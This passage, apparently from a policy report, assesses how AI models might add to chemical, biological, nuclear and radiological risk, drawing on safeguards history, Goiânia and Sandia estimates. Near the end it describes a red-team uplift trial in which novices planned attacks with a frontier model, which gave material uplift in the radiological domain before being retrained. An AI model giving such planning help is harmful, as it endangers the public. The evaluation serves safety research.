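The risk that a contagious disease will rebound on the attacker works as a deterrent only if few people are able to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would release such a disease whatever the consequences. If 1,000 people were able to, the chance that any of them would is about 0.1 percent. If ten million people were able to, about ten would. An AI model that gave novices real help would therefore weaken this protection even if it made nobody more violent.

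### Evolution limits how deadly a disease can be

A germ that quickly kills or immobilises its host has less time to spread to another, so natural selection often works against diseases that are both extremely deadly and extremely contagious. *Extinction of the human species* describes a natural pandemic as very unlikely to be the primary cause of human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found only one mammal species that disease is known to have wiped out, a rat on Christmas Island.

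Ord replies that evolution favours germs that spread, and favours killing hosts only when that helps them spread. Someone trying to kill as many people as possible would have a different goal, so natural diseases may be a poor guide to what a person could design. This reply is only partly convincing, because illness would still keep people at home and a released germ would go on evolving. A designer might avoid the trade-off between deadliness and spread if it comes mainly from natural selection, but will face much of it if it comes mainly from the way illness limits contact.

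Natural diseases can kill very large numbers of people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that smallpox killed perhaps 500 million in the twentieth century. A novice who obtained an existing disease of that kind, without modifying it, would be far more dangerous than one who obtained sarin.

### Accidents

The argument from rebound applies only when somebody decides to release the disease, but diseases can also escape from laboratories. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory escapes between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the wider community and 29 to deaths. In 1977, an influenza strain that had disappeared about two decades earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It closely resembled strains from 1949 and 1950, and scientists now widely accept that it came from a laboratory. Most people who fell ill were under 21 and had mild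 symptoms, but the virus caused excess deaths among older people.

Those laboratories had trained staff and some safety rules, whereas a secret group would have neither the rules nor anyone to report a mistake to. When Aum's members contaminated themselves with sarin in 1994, they harmed no one else. The same mistake with a contagious disease could have started an epidemic before the group had decided whether to attack.

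## Nuclear weapons, fissile material and state programmes

To make a nuclear weapon, a state or group has to produce, buy or steal kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a pathogen reproduces itself, so a few infected people can start an epidemic. The need for this material has probably done more than secrecy to keep nuclear weapons rare. Nine states have them, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. But one detonation could do far more harm than any chemical attack, since the two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 killed more than 100,000 people.

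### Why knowledge is not the main barrier

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country would need to build a nuclear weapon, besides the will to do so. His list, which he calls incomplete, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, money, sites for building and testing, and institutions that can run a large construction project. An AI model might do some of the specialists' work, but it cannot supply the material, the plants or the money.

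The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but the plants that make fissile material are large, expensive and hard to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that producing the material gives off detectable emissions or requires big installations, whereas a state can do the final work on a weapon in small or scattered laboratories that outsiders rarely notice. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore watch the material most closely.

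### How governments control the material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspect their civilian nuclear facilities. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, and install seals and cameras. They spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a single year, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

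The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how much missing nuclear material its inspections should be able to detect. It is roughly the amount with which a country might be able to make a weapon. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the IAEA's values, including 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These values allow for losses during manufacture, so a weapon could contain less.

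IAEA inspectors see only particular facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the agency reaches conclusions only about selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The security of military stockpiles depends on each government's own guards.

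Export controls are meant to stop a country from buying what it cannot make. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on which equipment and materials need an export licence, but each enforces the rules itself. Intelligence agencies use satellites, intercepted messages and trade records to look for what inspectors and customs officers miss.

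### What smugglers have been caught with

Between 1993 and 2025, countries reported to the IAEA 4,626 incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359, or nearly 8 percent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Another 68 percent probably did not, and the IAEA had too little information to classify the rest. Only 14 percent of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium.

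Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon involved grams. A few involved kilograms, the last of them in 1994. A smuggler who obtained 10 grams of plutonium at a time would need 800 successful deals to collect one significant quantity, and each deal would give the police another chance to catch him.

These numbers cover only incidents that somebody noticed and that one of the 145 participating countries chose to report (American Nuclear Society, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). Nobody knows how many sales succeeded. Most traffickers appear to be opportunists with few resources, but Physics Today reports that a few recent cases looked better organised. Every seizure also means that somebody had already got the material past its guards. The record is good evidence that a terrorist group would find it very hard to buy enough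 for a weapon, but it can't rule out one large theft.

### Where the controls failed

Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors visit its declared sites while it ran a large weapons programme partly at undeclared ones. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Allison and Herzog describe how the discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader access in countries that accept it.

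The controls worked better in North Korea, at least at first. In 1992 inspectors found signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Other governments negotiated for years but failed to stop the programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

South Africa stayed outside the NPT while it built its weapons. In 1977 Soviet and American officials learned that it was preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert and pressed it to abandon the test. South Africa went on to build six weapons. It later dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and publicly disclosed the programme in 1993. No other country has given up nuclear weapons that it built itself.

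Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who brought enrichment designs to Pakistan from a job in the Netherlands, exploited weaknesses in export controls to sell nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of suppliers and middlemen. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying equipment to Libya, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

Libya is the most useful of these cases for thinking about AI because it had bought both equipment and weapon design documents. It was still a long way from producing fissile material when it agreed to give up its programme in December 2003. Written instructions were evidently not enough for a country with few specialists.

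| Country | Position under the NPT | What the controls missed or could not stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Member | Undeclared sites and foreign purchases | Inspectors uncovered the programme after the 1991 war |
| South Africa | Outside until 1991 | A programme in a country that had not accepted full inspections | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| North Korea | Member until 2003 | A false declaration that inspectors detected | First test in 2006 |
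| Libya | Member | Purchases from the Khan network | Gave up the programme in 2003 |
| Iran | Member | Loss of access after military attacks | Unresolved in November 2026 |

### Iran's missing stockpile

In 2026 the IAEA could not say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. On June 12, 2025, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. The United States joined the bombing later that month, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

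The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attacks began. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* describes this as enough for 10 weapons if enriched further. That figure comes from dividing the stock's uranium-235 content, about 265 kilograms, by the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms, which gives between 10 and 11. The agency had also seen regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The only facility inspectors could visit was the Bushehr power plant.

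The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on September 9, 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy (2026). According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. The agency's statute had required the board to report Iran since the finding of June 2025, 15 months earlier, but the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that the board repeatedly delayed the report to give Iran more time.

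Two months later, the IAEA told its members that it still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran says its programme is peaceful. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued on November 29 that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). In September, some Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

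Iran's case shows how much depends on keeping track of fissile material. Having already enriched uranium on this scale, Iran has solved many of the problems an AI model might advise it on, and AI developers' policies do not affect whether inspectors can enter the tunnels.

### A terrorist group with stolen material

Even excellent advice is nearly useless to a terrorist group without fissile material, but it could matter a great deal to a group that already has it, because design and engineering would then be the main obstacles.

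Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing enough fissile material, and then a 1 in 100 chance of turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 10 million. If an AI model raises the second chance to 1 in 10, the overall chance rises to 1 in a million. If a success would kill 100,000 people, the model adds 0.09 expected deaths for each group that tries. A developer who considered only the model's help, and not the difficulty of stealing the material, would see a tenfold increase rather than this small number.

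Better guards could cancel that increase. If they made theft ten times less likely to succeed, the group's overall chance would return to 1 in 10 million. Guards also work against groups that use no AI. The danger from the model would rise, though, if a state collapsed and lost control of its stocks, because the first barrier would be much weaker.

### A state with plants and too few specialists

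A state that has plants, or is building them, could gain more from AI. It has the money and the territory, but it may lack people who have done the work before. AI could help it find and correct mistakes sooner. The main benefit would probably be a shorter programme, which would give other governments fewer chances to discover and stop it.

Suppose other governments have a 20 percent chance each year of discovering and ending a secret nuclear weapons programme. A programme that takes 10 years has about an 11 percent chance of being completed. If AI cuts the time to 8 years, the chance rises to about 17 percent. The state could have built the weapon without AI, but AI makes it about 50 percent more likely to succeed.

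A secret programme could also employ fewer people, leaving fewer who might talk. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders kept useful experts out for the same reason. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hide a programme, those that "hedge" by building skills under a legal civilian programme, and those that race openly for a weapon. AI would probably help the hiders most, because a state that hedges can train its engineers in the open and one that races has already accepted that others will notice.

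### Can AI replace experience?

Whether nuclear risks warrant the same AI precaution as biological risk depends partly on how much of the skill needed to make the weapons can be written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that has not been, and perhaps cannot be, put into words or symbols. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued from the history of the weapons and the recollections of designers that such knowledge is crucial to making them. They wrote that if all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". A later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

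They summarised the argument in The Independent with a story about the Manhattan Project. Its physicists had expected making fissile material to be the hard part, and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. So although fissile material is the main barrier, a state that has it may still be some way from a weapon.

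The Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos but still needed four years after the war to test its first weapon. Much of that time went to producing fissile material, so the delay is only partial evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge.

The definition leaves open whether AI could acquire such skills. A model trained on text is unlikely to teach a skill that nobody can put into words. But if a skill could be put into words and nobody has done so yet, a state could record its own engineers' work and train a model on the records. A model might also help people learn faster from their own mistakes by suggesting many things to try.

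Allison and Herzog think AI may lower the tacit knowledge barrier, and that in the worst case the most advanced systems could rival whole design teams within a few years. They cite a sceptic, Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier equipment. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is commercial and general-purpose, unlike that equipment, so states will already have people who know how to use it. This is a fair point about using a chatbot but less persuasive about building a weapon, because knowing how to use the software is different from knowing how to do the engineering.

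Their paper also includes a simple model in which P scores the ability to hide a programme, D scores the ability to detect it, and the hider's advantage is P − D. The model starts with P at 20 and D at 50, so detection leads by 30 points. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and slowing as the technology matures. D improves in occasional steps, because governments have usually upgraded their methods after a crisis, as they did after Iraq.

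If P doubles every two years, it overtakes D after about two years and eight months. One government improvement worth 10 points delays this by only about six months. But if the S-shaped curve flattens out at 45, P never overtakes D. The result therefore depends heavily on where AI progress levels off, which nobody knows. Allison and Herzog say the scores are abstract and the model is not a prediction. AI could also raise D, for instance by searching satellite images and trade records, although international agencies adopt new tools slowly.

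### What refusals can do against a state

Refusals work only if the person asking has to use the developer's model. A state can instead download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own computers. No company can then see the questions, and the state can retrain the model not to refuse. A state with enough money and computing power could also train its own model, using documents from its weapons programme that no commercial developer has seen.

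The benefit of refusals is therefore at most the gap between the best restricted model and the best model the state can run itself. If open-weight models are a year behind, refusals deny the state only the last year of progress in AI. This may help against a programme that depends on speed. But a year-old model may already be good enough for most of the work, in which case refusing gains very little.

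A secret programme also has a reason to avoid a foreign company's chatbot, because its questions would reveal what it was working on. An American company that noticed them could tell the US government. Monitoring for suspicious use might therefore be more useful than refusing to answer, though a careful state would probably not ask.

Theft is a more serious concern. A state that cannot train a leading model might steal one and keep its questions private. Google assumes that the attackers who would gain most from a stolen model lack the skill to steal it. That is reasonable for a small group working on a pathogen, but it is a poor assumption for a country with a nuclear programme, which probably also has an intelligence service.

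### How much precaution is worth taking

The history of nuclear controls supports the view that precaution by AI developers adds little. The states that got nuclear weapons did so without AI, and most of those that failed lacked fissile material, lost a war or changed their minds. Terrorist groups lack the material too. States can use other models, and refusing to answer a physics student does not hinder the few governments that could build a weapon. A developer may also find it hard to test what its model can output about weapon design, since US law restricts access to that information.

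The case for strict precaution starts from the size of the harm. Suppose an AI model raises each of five states' chances of getting nuclear weapons by two percentage points, which adds an average of 0.1 nuclear-armed states. If each new nuclear-armed state brings a 1 percent chance of a war that kills 10 million people, the model adds 10,000 expected deaths, about twice the higher estimates of the death toll from the chemical attack on Halabja. The assumed numbers are guesses, but the example shows how a small effect on a few governments could matter more than a large effect on many would-be poisoners.

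Both arguments can be right, because the first is mainly about refusals and the second is about the danger. In this example, refusals that prevented only 1 percent of the added harm would save 100 expected lives, while theft protection that prevented half would save 5,000. Theft protection also doesn't deny ordinary users answers, as refusals do. Because there are few capable recipients, other targeted measures are practical too, such as checking who is behind an organisation that wants fewer restrictions, or refusing accounts to a known weapons programme.

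A threshold based on novices would miss this danger. A better test would measure how much time the model could save a team of experts who already have plants. This is closer to what Anthropic's 2025 threshold for state programmes covered.

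## Radiological weapons and the control of radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories already use the radioactive material that a radiological weapon scatters, so it is easier to obtain than the material for a nuclear weapon, but a radiological weapon is also far less deadly. According to government studies, a dirty bomb would probably do most of its harm through contamination, evacuation and fear.

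### Radiation without a nuclear explosion

Blast and heat kill most of the early victims of a nuclear explosion. A radiological weapon produces no comparable blast or heat. BMK, an Austrian government ministry, illustrates the difference with the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. The accident scattered 200 times as much radioactivity over Europe as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs together spread over Japan, but the reactor explosion destroyed far less than the bombs did.

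A very large dose of radiation within a short time burns the skin and damages bone marrow, and it can kill within weeks. A small dose has no immediate effect but slightly raises the chance of cancer years later. When an explosion scatters a fixed amount of radioactive material over a wide area, most people there receive small doses, so the bounded-harm argument applies to radiological weapons as it does to chemical ones. However, radioactive contamination can last much longer than most chemical agents, because caesium-137, a common radioactive material, takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity.

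### Goiânia, 1987

The best-measured case of a radioactive source contaminating a city was an accident in Goiânia, Brazil. In September 1987, scavengers took part of a cancer-treatment machine from a disused clinic and sold it for scrap. The part contained caesium-137, which glowed in the dark. For about two weeks, people handled the caesium and gave some to relatives and friends without knowing what it was.

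The IAEA's *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988) reports four deaths and 28 people with radiation burns. According to the IAEA's journal, twenty people went to hospital, and a monitoring station in a stadium screened more than 112,000 people over two months. About 250 of them, or one in 450, were contaminated.

Workers demolished seven homes and several other buildings and removed the topsoil from large areas. The clean-up left 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste by the IAEA's count, or 3,000 according to *Goiania's Legacy*, an account published by IRPA, the international association for radiation protection. The waste has to stay isolated for 300 years, about ten half-lives of caesium-137, after which roughly a thousandth of the radioactivity will remain.

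The Goiânia accident is a poor guide to how many people an attack would kill. Its worst-affected victims were in close contact with the caesium for days, whereas people near an explosion would leave if they could. But an attacker could choose a much busier place. The accident is better evidence about disruption, since one small source killed four people and led the authorities to check more than 100,000 for contamination.

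### What a deliberate release might cost

Nobody has reported a successful attack with a dirty bomb, although Euronews (2019) notes that some terrorist groups have tried to build one. No deliberate release of radioactive material has caused mass deaths. The best-known radiological killing had one intended victim, the former Russian security officer Alexander Litvinenko, who died of polonium-210 poisoning in London in 2006.

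Estimates of the damage therefore come from models. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, studied two hypothetical dirty bombs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the main results in *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019).

| Sandia's estimate (as reported by GAO) | Larger device | Smaller device |
|---|---|---|
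| Immediate deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |
| People evacuated | 195,000 | 102,000 |
| Deaths from the evacuation | 1,500 | 800 |
| Economic damage | $30 billion | $24 billion |

In both cases about one evacuee in 130 dies, which suggests that the death estimates follow almost directly from the number of evacuees. The estimates exclude anyone killed by the explosion. The smaller device displaces about half as many people, but its damage costs only a fifth less.

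Much of this harm depends on how the government responds. In a presentation on its work, Sandia National Laboratories said it used a relocation threshold of 5 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) over two years, which it described as guidance rather than law. People receive about that much from natural sources in the same period. A government that set a higher threshold would relocate fewer people.

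Radiation-protection specialists commonly assume that 1,000 millisieverts adds about 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer. By a rough calculation, an evacuation that kills one in 130 evacuees saves lives overall only if the average evacuee would otherwise have received more than about 150 millisieverts, or 30 times the threshold. Evacuating only people close to the release might meet that condition, but evacuating everyone above the threshold might not. A government could therefore reduce the death toll by planning a calmer and smaller evacuation.

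Radioactive contamination is expensive even without panic. In 2019, a small quantity of caesium-137 accidentally leaked at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the leak caused $156 million in damage, displaced more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff, and closed the building from May 2019 to April 2021. Most of the city carried on as usual. Clean-up and lost use of property would also be a large part of the cost of an attack.

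### Incidents in 2026

Countries reported 147 incidents to the IAEA's database in 2024. Three were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 123 were not, and the IAEA lacked the information to classify the other 21 (IAEA, 2025). The number rose to 236 in 2025, but Shorouk News' *55% من سرقات المواد النووية منذ عام 1993 حدثت أثناء النقل* (2026) attributes the rise to countries reporting older cases late.

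In London on April 17, 2026, a pro-Iranian group posted a video claiming that it had sent drones carrying radioactive material to the Israeli embassy. The police closed Kensington Gardens for two days. The Atlantic Council's *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical. Europe needs to respond* counts this as a radiological incident, but the police found nothing hazardous, according to Eastern Eye's *London park reopens after embassy alert; counter-terror police investigate arson* (2026). Also on April 17, Polish border guards stopped a traveller with a contaminated banknote, which harmed nobody.

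A false alarm in Germany had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Two men hunting for Easter eggs in a garden found a vial marked "Polonium 210", and 138 emergency workers responded. Initial measurements detected no radiation, according to UNN's *In Germany, a vial labeled "Polonium-210" was found*.

In July 2026, the radiation detector on a Texas patrol car picked up radiation from a caesium-137 capsule under a road near Midland. The capsule dated from 1967 and had decayed to about a quarter of its original strength. Officials recovered it without injuries, but FOX 4's *Highly radioactive capsule found buried in West Texas* (2026) reports that they could not say how it got there.

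### How governments control radioactive sources

Doctors use radioactive sources to treat cancer, manufacturers use them to sterilise medical instruments, and engineers use them to check welds for flaws. The United States alone has these sources at thousands of sites. Governments cannot lock up all this material without giving up its benefits, so they control it according to how dangerous it is.

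The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) ranks sources in five categories as a basis for this graded approach. The ranking compares the amount of material in a source with the amount that could permanently injure somebody. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) gives the multiples that US regulators use:

- Category 1: at least 1,000 times that amount.
- Category 2: from 10 to 1,000 times.
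- Category 3: from 1 to 10 times.
- Categories 4 and 5: smaller amounts, which are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

A source with 40 times the injurious amount therefore falls into category 2. Category 1 includes the sources in cancer-therapy machines and in irradiators, which expose blood, medical instruments or other items to radiation. According to *Categories of radiation sources*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), being close to an unshielded category 1 source for between a few minutes and an hour would probably be fatal.

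A hospital or company in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state regulator to hold radioactive sources. The strictest rules apply to the two most dangerous categories. Licence holders must investigate the background of anyone with unescorted access and be able to detect unauthorised entry at any time. They must also report each major step in a source's life, from manufacture to disposal, to a national tracking system. Sellers must check a buyer's licence before handing over a source.

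Replacing a radioactive source goes further than guarding it, because it removes the material that could be stolen. A US programme helps hospitals and universities pay to replace caesium irradiators with machines that contain no radioactive material. In 2008 the US National Research Council recommended replacing caesium chloride, the compound involved at Goiânia, with lower-risk alternatives. Old equipment also needs attention, as the Goiânia caesium came from a disused cancer-treatment device. In August 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced that it and a Pentagon agency had removed a cobalt-60 source from Guatemala (NNSA, 2026). That source also came from a disused cancer-treatment device, according to Fox News' *US removes radioactive cancer-treatment material from Central American country* (2026).

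States keep fissile material at relatively few sites, and international inspectors check the civilian stocks. National regulators do most of the checking of radioactive sources, and they have to watch many more owners, most of them hospitals and businesses whose main work has nothing to do with security. However, the worst result of stealing a radioactive source is much less severe than that of stealing fissile material.

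The lower material barrier leaves more room for advice to matter. This may help explain why *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. But an AI model cannot help an attacker use a source that has been replaced or that the attacker cannot reach.

### Deaths or economic damage

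US agencies disagree about which harms to count. The NRC bases its security rules on deaths and direct injuries from radiation. NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security also give great weight to the cost of clean-up and lost property. In 2018, GAO and the National Academies of Sciences brought together 18 experts, who generally agreed that economic effects and evacuation deaths were the most relevant measures. The NRC called GAO's report unbalanced and said its evidence was not a sufficient basis for changing the rules, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Blasts GAO's Conclusion About Nuclear-Security Inadequacies*.

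AI developers face the same choice. The table compares Sandia's estimates with the NRC's criterion and OpenAI's two thresholds, one in its Preparedness Framework and a lower one in its legal document.

| What counts | Threshold | Sandia's estimate | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths from radiation (NRC) | No number | None | No |
| Deaths and grave injuries (Preparedness Framework) | Thousands | 800 to 1,500 deaths from evacuation; injuries not given | Probably not |
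| Economic damage (Preparedness Framework) | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $24 billion to $30 billion | No |
| Deaths (legal document) | More than 50 | 800 to 1,500 from evacuation | Yes, if evacuation deaths count |
| Economic damage (legal document) | More than $1 billion | $24 billion to $30 billion | Yes |

A radiological attack therefore easily meets the legal threshold for economic damage, but it meets the threshold for deaths only if the developer counts people who die in the evacuation. It probably does not meet the Preparedness Framework's threshold for either.

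That last result depends on the framework's odd treatment of deaths and economic damage. Suppose a government will spend up to $10 million to prevent one death, which is close to the figures US agencies use. OpenAI's death threshold, taken as two thousand deaths, is then equivalent to $20 billion, about a tenth of the roughly $200 billion at which its economic threshold starts. At the same exchange rate, the $30 billion in damage from Sandia's larger device is equivalent to 3,000 deaths. Adding the 1,500 evacuation deaths gives 4,500, which would pass the death threshold. But OpenAI's text treats deaths and damage as alternatives, so they are not added together.

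There is a good argument against counting all the economic damage, because some of it comes from fear, which an attacker can cause without radioactive material. The DGAP, a German foreign-policy think tank, considers mass disruption from fear of radiation the main effect of a dirty bomb and the reason it appeals to terrorists. A video alone closed a London park for two days, and no chatbot refusal could have prevented that. A developer could reasonably count only the costs that require real contamination, as at Harborview.

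Counting contamination would still greatly change how much evidence a developer should want. The earlier example, in which a 0.1 percent suspicion justified safeguards against a pandemic that would kill a million people, implies that safeguards are justified when the expected toll is at least 1,000 deaths. On the same assumptions, deaths from radiation alone would not justify safeguards at any level of suspicion. The 1,500 evacuation deaths alone would justify them only at a suspicion of about 67 percent. Including the $30 billion lowers that to about 22 percent, close to the 20 percent for a chemical attack on the scale of Halabja.

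## What tests show AI adds in each domain

The case for treating the four weapon classes differently has so far rested on history and on worked examples with invented numbers. Some researchers have measured what AI adds more directly by giving one group of novices an AI model and another only the internet. Almost all of these trials are about biology. In the one large trial that covered all four classes, the researchers confirmed uplift for radiological weapons and found the least sign of it for biological ones. This is nearly the opposite of what most frontier safety frameworks assume.

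### A trial in all four domains

Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested an unnamed frontier model before its release. They invited more than 7,000 people and report 527 usable participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. Each participant spent six hours planning an attack with one class of weapon, following a scenario from the researchers.

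The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups of 35 to 49 people. One group used the model from the start, and another had only the internet. The third planned with only the internet, then returned on a second day to improve the plan with the model's help. This gave two measures of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the advantage of people who used the model from the start over people with only the internet. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement in a plan when its author revises it with the model.

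A panel of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Technical experts judged whether the science was accurate and complete. Operational experts, who knew about terrorism from research, policing, the military or intelligence work, judged whether the attacker would get caught. Both groups also estimated each plan's overall chance of success. Each plan received four to six ratings.

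Uplift counted as "material" only if at least one score improved in both comparisons and the improvement was statistically significant after correcting for the number of scores compared. The improvement also had to equal at least 10 percent of the score's range, so that small but real gains would not count. For an estimated probability, that means at least ten percentage points.

Only the radiological domain passed, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as "slightly above" the threshold when comparing their results with other studies. They also ran three checks that don't compare the model with the internet. Experts had to rate the model's instruction as equal to a PhD-level teacher's in at least 10 percent of cases, the model had to give practical technical instruction for more than 70 percent of the plans, and the finished plans had to be likely enough to work. All four domains passed the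 two checks on instruction. The table shows the estimates for plans written or revised with the model, with the technical experts' average followed by the operational experts' average.

| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Chance of delivering the weapon | Threshold | Chance of at least 100 casualties | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% / 23% | 55% | 11% / 19% | 3% |
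| Biological | No | 19% | 7% / 25% | 26% | 2.6% / 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% / 25% | 7% | 21% / 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear (smuggling of material) | No | 26% | 8% / 14% | 17% | Not estimated | None |

Gupta and colleagues compared the lower figure in each pair with a historical threshold. Of 387 known chemical plots, for example, 214 (55 percent) led to the use of an agent and 11 (3 percent) caused at least 100 casualties. The nuclear threshold was 17 percent because authorities failed to recover the material in 4 of 23 known thefts or transfers.

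The chemical result shows that good teaching does not guarantee uplift. Experts rated the model's chemistry instruction as expert-level about as often as its radiological instruction, but people with the model wrote chemical plans that were not materially better than those of people without it. Presumably the internet already provided most of what they needed. The operational parts of the chemical plans did improve when people revised them with the model, and this gain came close to the threshold.

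After the trial, the developers added training examples targeting the weaknesses they had found and updated the model's content filter. When they repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, though Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the retest. If the fix worked as well as they say, a developer can deal with a problem in one domain without imposing the same restrictions on the others.

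### How much weight the radiological result can bear

Nobody carried out the plans, so the estimates of success are experts' guesses, and they look high. The experts gave these novices a 21 percent chance of causing 100 casualties, but none of the 42 known radiological plots did so. The comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, because experts who overrate plans written with the model probably overrate the others too.

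The ten-point rule is a bigger problem, because it is harder to meet in a domain where success is unlikely. Technical experts gave the biological plans made with the model an average 7 percent chance of delivering the weapon, so the model cannot have added ten percentage points to that chance. Even an increase from 1 percent to 7 would not have met the rule. Biology could have met it on another score, such as accuracy, but did not. Still, "no material uplift" is compatible with a model that multiplies a small chance several times over, and even a small chance matters a great deal for a contagious disease.

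The historical thresholds also differ by domain. Chemical plans needed a 55 percent chance of delivery, while radiological plans needed only 7 percent because so few real radiological plots made any progress. Chemical plans would have passed both radiological thresholds. The thresholds affect which domains appear to pass every check, but not the verdict on material uplift.

The participants' coursework also differed between groups. Those in the chemical, biological and radiological groups needed at least one college course in a relevant subject, but could not have finished a degree in it. Those in the nuclear group needed none and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. People who have studied a relevant subject are better placed to use a model's answers, so some of the difference in results between domains may be due to the participants' training.

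The goals were not equivalent either. The radiological plans had to expose 100 people to dangerous radiation, which sounds easier than causing 100 serious infections. The minimum of 100 casualties is also far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The biological plans aimed to infect 100 people at one event rather than start an epidemic, so the biology result concerns the kind of biological weapon most like a chemical one.

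The nuclear participants planned how to acquire and smuggle fissile material, but did not design a weapon or run an enrichment plant. The finding of no meaningful uplift supports the view that a chatbot gives a small group little help in obtaining the material. It has no bearing on whether AI would help a state that already has the plants but lacks specialists.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, the rule required gains in both comparisons, but Gupta and colleagues mention only generative uplift when they describe the radiological result. Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model from the start a 28 percent chance of delivery, against 17 percent for plans that people revised with it, so the benefit seems to have depended on starting with the model. Second, Gupta and colleagues report no refusal rates. If the model refused questions about biology more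 often than questions about radiation, the same pattern would appear even if its knowledge of biology were just as useful.

Despite these limitations, the finding has some value because it comes from the only large study in which people in all four domains went through roughly the same procedure. It is fairly good evidence that uplift in one domain doesn't predict uplift in another. A developer that had tested this model only on biology would have missed the one domain in which it failed. OpenAI uses biology tests as the indicator for chemical weapons and has no threshold for radiological ones.

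### Trials in biology laboratories

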